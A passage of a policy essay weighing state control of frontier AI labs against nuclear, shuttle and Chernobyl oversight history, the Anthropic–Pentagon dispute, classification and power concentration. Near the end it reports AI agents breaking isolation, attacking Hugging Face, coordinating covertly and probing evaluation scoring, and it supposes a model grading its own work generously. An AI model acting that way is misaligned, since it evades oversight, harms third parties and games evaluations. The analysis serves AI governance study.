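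AEC officials hoped that a low probability would make these figures less alarming, so they hired a company to estimate it. American reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. If the risk were 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be *(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰*, or about 5%, so the company could be 95% sure only that the risk was below 1 in 500. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Experts thought the true risk was far smaller, perhaps one in a billion, but the record was much too short to show it.

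Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, discussed the drafts with an industry committee in January 1965. The five commissioners who headed the agency didn't hear about the problem until 17 March. They feared that opponents of nuclear power would use the figures. But they also wanted Congress to extend a law under which the government covered part of the damage from an accident, and a finding that an accident would be harmless would have weakened the case for it. On 18 June they sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident was less likely than in 1957 but that the damage could be "substantially more". They gave no numbers.

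One commissioner, John Palfrey, had wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too big for the manufacturers to bear. He eventually went along with the others and told an inquirer that no new report existed. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the drafts became public in 1973 after the Union of Concerned Scientists made a freedom-of-information request. Walker thinks that scientists lost little from the secrecy because the drafts contained no major discovery, but that the AEC's commitment to nuclear power had compromised its work as a regulator.

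A dispute over emergency cooling did more harm to the agency. By the late 1960s, reactors were so large that a melted core might break out of the building meant to contain it. Safety now depended on a system that would flood the core with water if a pipe broke. The AEC planned to test such a system in a working reactor, but the division that ran the tests also developed new reactors. According to Walker, the division ignored the regulators' appeals for a study of how a plant could survive a meltdown, and didn't always tell them what its research would cost or when it would finish. Tests that the AEC had scheduled for 1971 didn't begin until December 1978, after its successor had taken over. By then dozens of large plants had licences.

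Late in 1970, engineers in Idaho ran small-scale tests with an electrically heated model of a reactor core. Most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe. The AEC issued interim rules for cooling systems in 1971 and held hearings on them, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. Opponents of nuclear power could question the AEC's own specialists, and several from its laboratories testified that they doubted the rules. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, for example by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

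Later reactor tests suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. The AEC may therefore have been right about the equipment, but it had licensed plants before it knew whether the cooling would work. Its own specialists had doubts all along, but it took hostile outsiders to get those doubts onto the record.

President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The new regulator had its own research office and no duty to promote nuclear power. That removed the conflict of interest, but it didn't ensure that warnings would reach the people who needed them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was at low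 power and wasn't damaged. The regulator and the manufacturer both knew about the incident, but nobody properly warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later and lost half the core.

### Two space shuttles

NASA had an elaborate procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to fly. Contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers at NASA's centers reviewed them, and the shuttle program's manager and a senior official at headquarters made the final decision.

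Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket motors, knew that hot gas sometimes eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed their joints. In July 1985, after one of these seals failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at the Marshall center, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore at headquarters and Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

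On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at *Challenger*'s launch the next morning would be around 26°F (−3°C), far below anything in their flight data. Cold rubber is slower to seal a gap. After a first telephone conference, Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought the company was asking for a delay and said that Aldrich should be told. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

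That evening Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later testified that he was used to proving it was safe to fly, but this time he seemed to have to prove it wasn't. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

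The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if those who made the decision had known all the facts. Moore and Aldrich had the formal authority, but Reinartz, Mulloy and a few executives in Utah held the real authority that night. NASA had already been playing down the joint's problems in its management briefings as they got worse, as the Presidential Commission also found. NASA was planning 15 flights for 1986, and a serious seal problem would have grounded the whole fleet. After the accident, the fleet was grounded for 32 months.

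In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. This time managers knew about the strike within a day or so, but they didn't pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The shuttle broke up on its way home, and again seven people died. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the accident board found a "broken safety culture" that put cost and schedule ahead of safety. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte. The board recommended that an independent engineering authority control all technical requirements and any waivers from them, which would have prevented Mulloy from waiving his own constraint.

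In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight ended safely. Unlike Moore and Aldrich, Griffin heard the objections before deciding. Getting the evidence to someone who can stop a launch helps a lot, but that person may still decide to go ahead.

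### Chernobyl

The Soviet state owned the institutes that designed RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, as well as the plants that ran them and the body that regulated them. It could change the design, restrict how operators used the reactors or shut them all down. It also had evidence that the reactors' emergency shutdown system was dangerous.

An operator shuts down a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay in the channel below the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up as the rod came down and the graphite pushed the water out. Full insertion took 18 seconds. If the rods still in the core had the effect of only about seven standard ones, an emergency shutdown would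 raise reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) for about the first eight seconds.

Engineers discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the unit at Chernobyl that later exploded. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the rods and limit how far operators could withdraw them, but he did neither. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

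An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already pointed to problems with the design. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, concluded that insiders understood this at the time, while the official explanation was a manufacturing defect. Nobody told the other plants' operators the real cause. In 1976 the institute in charge of the reactor's science called for a faster shutdown system, but ten years later the RBMKs still didn't have one.

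On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test at very low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. They knew the core was supposed to contain a minimum number of rods, but thought the purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. They didn't know that going below the minimum could make a shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the number of rods in the core was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably added to a power surge that destroyed the reactor. The IAEA says nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

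Less than six weeks later, the Soviet authorities announced the main technical changes. One was to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The state could have ordered this in 1983, although the reactors would have produced somewhat less electricity. Its regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to resist the pressure for production. The designers, who understood the flaw best, would have had to admit that their reactor broke the state's safety rules.

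The state also used its control of the evidence after the accident. In August 1986 its experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking rules, and didn't mention the flaw in the rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this account became the basis of the IAEA advisers' first report. The advisers corrected it in 1992 but still criticized the operators, for example for letting the cooling water enter the core close to boiling. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed this and that it couldn't always be avoided. He was hardly neutral, but the Soviet commission also found that several of the alleged violations broke no rule.

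### Rickover's navy

Naval Reactors designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains the crews who run them and oversees them until the ships retire. Hyman Rickover, an electrical engineer and naval officer, built the programme in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. His successors serve eight-year terms by law. The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so the same person is responsible for a reactor's design and its safe operation at sea.

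The headquarters is small. In 2003 it had 380 people, about half of them engineers, with few layers of management between them and the director. Contractors ran the laboratories and shipyards, as they did for the AEC, but Rickover placed his own representatives there and had them write to him directly. Captains of nuclear ships also wrote to him about their reactors. He had his staff send him a carbon copy of everything they typed, including drafts. If an official in Reinartz's position had kept quiet, Rickover would probably have heard about the problem from someone else.

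Rickover also had the power to keep officers and ships from going to sea. He interviewed every officer who wanted to serve on a nuclear ship and rejected many of them. His organization still examines the crews, and a ship whose crew fails may have to stay in port until it passes. Rickover went along on the first sea trials of nearly all the nuclear submarines built in his time, so his own safety depended on their reactors. He once told Congress that he wanted the reactors to be safe enough for his own son to operate.

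The programme's narrow mission is to supply safe and reliable power to warships, not to decide where they sail or whom they fight. That narrowness may have contributed to the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, which killed all 129 men on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a leaking pipe had probably caused an electrical fault, which shut down the reactor and left the boat without the power to climb. The reactor may have shut down exactly as its designers intended, and Rickover's engineers afterwards made reactors quicker to restart.

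### Why the Navy did better

Naval Reactors achieved its record without separating promoters from regulators. Rickover was the Navy's loudest advocate of nuclear ships and also judged whether their reactors were safe, a dual role much like the AEC's for power stations. Outside experts reviewed his designs but couldn't overrule him.

He knew more than the heads of the other organizations. He could read a test report and argue with the engineer who wrote it, and he had several independent ways of finding out that something was wrong. The AEC's commissioners knew that an accident study was under way, but they learned of its troubling results about two months after an industry committee had discussed them. Moore and Aldrich depended on a chain of managers, any of whom could decide that a problem was minor. In the Soviet Union, the operators who controlled the shutdown button didn't have the designers'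 evidence.

A stop also disrupted the Navy less, because keeping a submarine in port over a reactor problem left it short of only one submarine. Admitting that the O-rings were unsafe meant grounding every shuttle, and admitting that the rods were unsafe meant restricting every RBMK in the country. Managers who know that a warning will halt the entire programme have a strong incentive to doubt it.

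The Navy's record is weaker evidence than it looks. Its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. American power reactors have run for nearly 5,000, with one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, one would expect about 1.4 accidents in 7,000 reactor-years, and the chance of none would be *e*^(−1.4), or about one in four. Some of the difference could therefore be luck, and some could be because naval reactors are smaller and spend much of their time at low power.

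Failures are probably over-represented among these examples, because accidents lead to inquiries, whereas a public body that quietly stops something in time leaves little for historians to find. Naval Reactors, by contrast, is famous because it succeeded, and some of the praise for it came from its own alumni. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which recommended it to NASA as a model, had a long-serving Naval Reactors official as its executive secretary and five more people from the programme on its support staff.

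The Navy's approach is also hard to copy. NASA had already begun exchanging safety practices with Naval Reactors when it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. According to SpaceRef, Admiral Frank Bowman, who directed Naval Reactors in 2003, told a congressional hearing that he wasn't qualified to suggest changes for NASA, though he believed the agency could draw useful conclusions from his testimony.

### What a state AI lab could copy

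A government that took over a frontier lab could write some of the Navy's rules into law, but others depend on the technology or on what the government wants.

| Condition | Naval Reactors | State-run AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| The head can judge the evidence herself | Yes | If the law required a technical background |
| Staff can report past their managers | Yes | If the law protected them |
| The head outlasts a president | Eight-year term | If Congress fixed the term |
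| The mission is narrow | Yes | Unlikely |
| One unit can stop while the rest carry on | Yes | Only for minor problems |
| Staff understand how the machine fails | Largely | No |

The conditions that a law could meet are worth having, and Congress would have to insist on them. Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force, is a lawyer. He may be able to run a large organization well, but he would have to rely on others to tell him what a 60% reading on the index meant. The people who could best judge it are at the labs, and most of them have spent their careers trying to make AI more capable. That needn't rule them out, since Rickover had likewise spent his career developing nuclear ships.

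A narrow mission would be much harder to arrange for a state AI lab, because presidents would want it to help the armed forces, speed up science and stay ahead of China. Each aim would give someone in the government a reason to resist a halt, as the AEC's reactor developers did when safety research threatened to slow them down. The lab's head could limit herself to making models safe and leave their uses to other agencies. But she would still have to decide how fast to build the next model, and those agencies would want to influence that decision.

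How much a lab would lose by stopping would depend on what had gone wrong. If one model misbehaved, the lab could withdraw it and use another. If AI were speeding up research too fast for anyone to supervise, the lab would have to halt nearly all of its frontier work, and its managers would be in the same position as NASA's managers in 1985.

Reactor engineers also had time to learn from reactors that resembled one another. The Navy ran a prototype on land before the first nuclear submarine went to sea, and crews have trained on land-based reactors ever since. AI researchers can experiment on smaller models, but larger ones sometimes behave in ways the smaller ones didn't, and a lab may replace its best model every few months. The RBMK's designers had measured their reactor's flaw more than two years before the accident and did nothing about it. A warning about AI would usually be vaguer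 than that measurement and easier to dismiss.

Suppose the state owns the invented lab when its index reaches 60%. The staff who compile the index tell the manager in charge of the run planned for day 14. He reasonably suspects that the new model is grading its own work too generously, and he doesn't want to alarm the director before he is sure. Nobody has hidden anything or broken a rule, and the run starts on time. Under Rickover's rules, the same staff would write to the director on day 0, and she would know enough to ask for the records and delay the run.

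The director's order to stop would also have to work. The operators at Chernobyl had the authority to press the emergency shutdown button, but pressing it probably made the accident worse. By the time a model leads 60% of a lab's research, its copies may also be running the tests, monitoring the other agents and maintaining the software that staff would use to shut them down. If the lab has never practised switching off all the copies, the director won't know what else will stop working until the first day of a real shutdown.

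## Would state control bring military aims and close off outside checks?

The armed forces would want a state AI lab's models, and opponents of state control worry that defence officials would start to set the lab's priorities. They fear that the military work would lead officials to classify what the lab does, which would keep out reviewers such as METR. The state would then have both the evidence that AI is speeding up and the power to stop it, but nobody outside could tell whether it was using them well. Some of this has already happened at labs that the state doesn't own.

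### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

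In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

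Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here".

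The government also wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department that had called Anthropic a risk, had begun to deploy it. By June the NSA was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. This work didn't cross either red line, because Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations.

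Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation under one law was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't think this law required bad intent, and thought it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

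Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

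For now, the government is both avoiding Anthropic and buying from it. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams on a government cloud service that can handle work under arms-export rules (unwire.hk, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*, 2026).

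### Should a lab be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that the next company to impose its own terms on the military may have worse values than Anthropic. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons with no human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI.

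Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier may decline to sell. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another company, but she objected to its punishing Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), warns that under the appeals court's reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply chain risk.

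An elected government has the better claim to set the rules, but in this dispute a single department was setting them for itself. An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and Congress hasn't decided how far the government may use AI to combine data it can already collect legally. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have far more democratic legitimacy than either Hegseth's memo or Anthropic's terms of service.

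Anthropic's refusal also achieved less than either side suggests, because the Pentagon could turn to other labs. The refusal may still have influenced those labs. In July, OpenAI published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons from its military contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

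A state-owned lab couldn't have refused. Anthropic had other customers, although it told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A state-owned lab would have one owner and perhaps one source of money, and it couldn't take that owner to court. Anthropic's lawsuit also made public Amodei's emails with Michael and the four-page memo behind the designation. The same dispute inside a state lab would probably have led to a few resignations, without any documents becoming public.

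### Would the military also control the stop?

The dispute was about how the military could use finished models. Neither of Anthropic's red lines limits how fast it trains new ones. The case is therefore strong evidence that defence officials will press for fewer restrictions on use, but weaker evidence that they would resist a halt to training.

Michael's memo gives some reason to expect that military officials would resist a halt to models already in service. One of his fears was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. But the fear makes sense for any army that depends on a model, because its generals want a guarantee that nobody can switch the model off. That guarantee would conflict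 with a shutdown order. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand assured access and override rights if frontier models become central to military work.

A pause in training would be easier for the military to accept, because the copies it already had would keep working. But the pause would still delay the next model, and a defence department that saw itself in a race with China would object to the delay.

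The military may also see safety behaviour as a defect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried about a model that "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Safety researchers sometimes train a model to refuse an instruction, and in a state lab with a strong military customer, they might have to justify every refusal as if it were a fault.

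Congress can limit military influence over an organization by placing it outside the Defense Department. In 1958 it created NASA as a civilian agency and left military space activities to the Defense Department. This separated the two only partly, since the space shuttle got a bigger cargo bay, and wings that let it glide much farther to either side of its path, to meet the Air Force's needs. But NASA stayed open enough for a presidential commission to question its managers in public after the *Challenger* disaster, while the government didn't officially acknowledge the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites, until 1992. Both agencies belonged to the same government, so state ownership alone doesn't determine how much outsiders can see.

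### How a rival might respond

The Chinese government could see even a civilian state lab as a military project. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. The race would also leave less time to make the AI controllable, and the winner's own democracy might not survive so much power in a few hands.

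Katzke and Futerman therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Some invented payoffs show how much this matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Your country races | 3 | 1 |

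If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth *4p* and racing is worth *3p + (1 − p)*, or *1 + 2p*. So holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth *1 + 4p*, always more than *4p*. The choice therefore depends on whether a country that won the race alone would be better off than one that had agreed with its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think it wouldn't be, because of the risks of war and of losing control.

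A state project could lower *p* because a new data centre under military command looks like an attempt at dominance, whereas a company might build the same one to sell chatbots. This is especially true if the project is openly a race, like the one the congressional commission proposed in 2024.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its project. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because China would be unlikely to let it proceed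 unchallenged. A huge secure site would be hard to hide from satellites and would show a rival where to attack.

But a country that feared American superintelligence would have the same reason to sabotage a private lab that was about to build it. Sabotage might also fail, since a lab can keep copies of a model in several places and destroying a data centre doesn't erase what its researchers know. It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. From abroad, a model that leads 60% of a lab's research looks much like one that leads 26%, so a rival might attack too late, or attack a lab that wasn't close to superintelligence.

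Chinese officials may also no longer see much difference between American labs and the American state. If the NSA is using Mythos against Chinese networks, a formal change of ownership may do little to alter their view.

State control could even raise *p*, because a government can't promise a rival that its labs will stop unless it has the power to stop them. The rival would also need to be able to check that the government was keeping its promise. A civilian project with inspectors might make an agreement easier, while a classified one would probably make it harder.

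### How classification would reach a lab

The risk of spying and sabotage is a real reason to keep some of a lab's work secret. A thief who copied a model could use it straight away, so even people who want open government might accept secrecy for the model and its defences. But the secrecy could spread to figures that outsiders need to scrutinise the lab, such as the share of research that a model leads.

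A 2009 executive order lets certain officials classify information whose release could damage national security. It covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A private lab's own research index usually falls outside the order. If the state bought the lab, nearly every record there would become eligible for classification.

Eligible information becomes classified only if an official decides that releasing it would do harm, and the order forbids classification to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But officials can often find another reason to classify embarrassing information. A jump from 26% to 60% might embarrass the lab's managers, but China might also learn from it how close the United States was to a breakthrough.

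Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about designing nuclear weapons, making their explosive material or using that material to produce energy is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In principle, the law covers even information that someone works out from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can apply that broadly.

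Congress hasn't passed anything like this for AI. If it made all information about speeding up frontier research born secret, a figure like METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup could be secret as soon as somebody calculated it. Congress could protect a model from theft without going that far.

Some secrecy is arriving even without state ownership. The NSA runs the voluntary pre-release tests under the June 2026 executive order, and it uses classified benchmarks. A private lab's model could therefore do alarmingly well on one of these tests and the public might never hear about it.

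Classification would also make it harder for the state to interpret its own evidence, because the researcher best able to explain the 60% might not be allowed to read the records behind it. Only staff with clearances could see the secret material, and people who aren't American citizens generally can't get a full clearance. jhallard expects this to split a lab's workforce and put up barriers between colleagues.

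### What outsiders found after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as outside reports from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain AI systems that may act against their developers.

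The reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

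A shorter statement saying only that agents had escaped a test and attacked a company would have left out the most useful details. If the agents had only tried to get the answers, OpenAI might have fixed the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer. Behavior aimed at the scoring system is harder to remove, because training rewards high scores. And if isolated agents can work out how to cooperate, a lab can't assume that each copy of a model is a separate risk.

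These reports came out because OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine what had happened. Private labs can keep secrets without classifying anything, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study.

If a classified state lab had caused the breach, Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack and could still have announced it. But the public might never have learned who was behind it, or that the agents had worked together. Outside investigators would have needed clearances, and Anthropic's vetting to handle Top Secret projects took 18 months. At that pace, an organization that applied on the day OpenAI traced the attack would be cleared around January 2028. The government can clear individuals much faster, but a state lab would still be wise to have investigators cleared in advance.

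### Who can look inside a classified programme?

Public bodies answer to several kinds of overseer that private labs mostly don't have. Some of these overseers can still operate when a programme is secret.

| Check | Private lab | Open state lab | Classified state lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | No direct requests | Yes, with exemptions | Mostly blocked |
| Inspector general | Only its federal work | Yes | Yes, with limits |
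| Government Accountability Office | Mainly its federal work | Yes | Often, with clearances |
| Congressional committees | By invitation or subpoena | Yes, in public | Mostly behind closed doors |
| Outside evaluators | If the lab agrees | If the lab or a law lets them in | Only if cleared |

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and government-controlled corporations, but it wouldn't cover a lab in which the state held only 5%. The Atomic Energy Commission's hidden drafts about accidents became public under the Act in 1973, but the Act exempts properly classified information. A judge can check whether officials were right to classify a document, though judges usually defer to officials on national security.

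An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing from inside a department and can see classified records. For a secret lab, an inspector general is probably the most useful of these checks, because staff can hand over evidence without leaking it. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. The energy secretary has no matching power, so the strength of this check would depend partly on which department owned the lab. Presidents can weaken the system by dismissing inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Pentagon. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

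The Government Accountability Office audits spending and programmes for Congress. Its staff with security clearances regularly examine secret weapons projects, although they have less access to the spy agencies. These auditors could check whether a lab followed its own stopping rules, but to judge an acceleration index they would need AI specialists, whom any auditor would struggle to hire.

Congressional committees control funding, so they can end a secret programme as well as ask about it. For the most closely held military programmes, the defense secretary can limit reports to the chair and senior opposition member of each of four committees. These eight people get little help from staff and can't publicly discuss what they learn.

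In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he couldn't say so. The public found out that June, when Edward Snowden illegally leaked documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. The congressional intelligence committees had had the evidence for years, but it had little effect until the leak.

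That weakness would matter a great deal at a classified AI lab. Suppose the lab's index reaches 60% on day 0 and the director approves the run on day 14. At a private lab like the one in the original example, the public would learn of the jump around day 18, if the company chose to publish it. At the classified lab, the figure might stay secret for decades. Staff who disagreed with the decision could go to prison for calling METR or a newspaper. They could instead go to the inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but either might take weeks to reply.

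## Would merging evidence and authority concentrate too much power?

If the state owned the frontier labs, a president who could halt a training run could also decide what the finished models did. At a classified lab, few people outside the government would know how the president was using them. If models become good enough to do most of the work of officials, analysts and soldiers, whoever commands the models will need far fewer people to cooperate.

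### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one centralized project with several competing ones. It is about the number of projects rather than who owns them, but a government that bought all the labs could easily run them as a single project.

With a single project, no Western lab would have to rush to beat another. Forethought expects this gain to be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could also restrain racing between separate labs. Rival labs can also push one another to be safer, since they have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan, bureaucracy might slow the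 project, and a government that had started it to beat China would find a pause harder to defend.

The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller labs combined. Forethought thinks centralizing would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China.

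A single project would more clearly concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president could give one project more attention than each of several labs.

For these reasons, Forethought judges that centralizing is "probably net bad", while insisting that the question is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident centralizing would be good. It lists seven ways it could be wrong:

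- Only a single project may be able to achieve good enough security.
- Regulation may fail to restrain racing between Western labs.
- China may be unable to speed up as much as the US.
- Someone may design a single project that shares its models and resists coups.
- AI takeover or the spread of dangerous weapons may matter more than concentrated power.
- The single project on offer may be a good one, or the realistic alternatives may be bad.
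- Centralization may happen whatever anyone wants.

The fifth could reverse the judgement. Suppose centralizing cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) by a tenth, but added two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, someone should favour centralizing only if they put the misalignment risk above 20%. At 10%, centralizing would remove one percentage point of that risk while adding two of dictatorship, whereas at 50% it would remove five. Forethought puts the misalignment risk below 10% and doubts that centralizing would reduce it much.

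### Are rival labs a firmer check than rules?

A single project could operate under strict rules, such as having to let many companies sell access to its models or stay out of political lobbying. Forethought replies that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a government could more easily go back on them. A competing lab, by contrast, would lose its customers if it stopped selling good models.

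Competition is a less reliable check than this suggests. A government that can repeal a rule can also merge the labs or license only one of them. Competition also didn't make Anthropic release the three internal models behind METR's finding. If a model is worth more to a lab for doing research than as a product, the lab has a good commercial reason to keep it internal.

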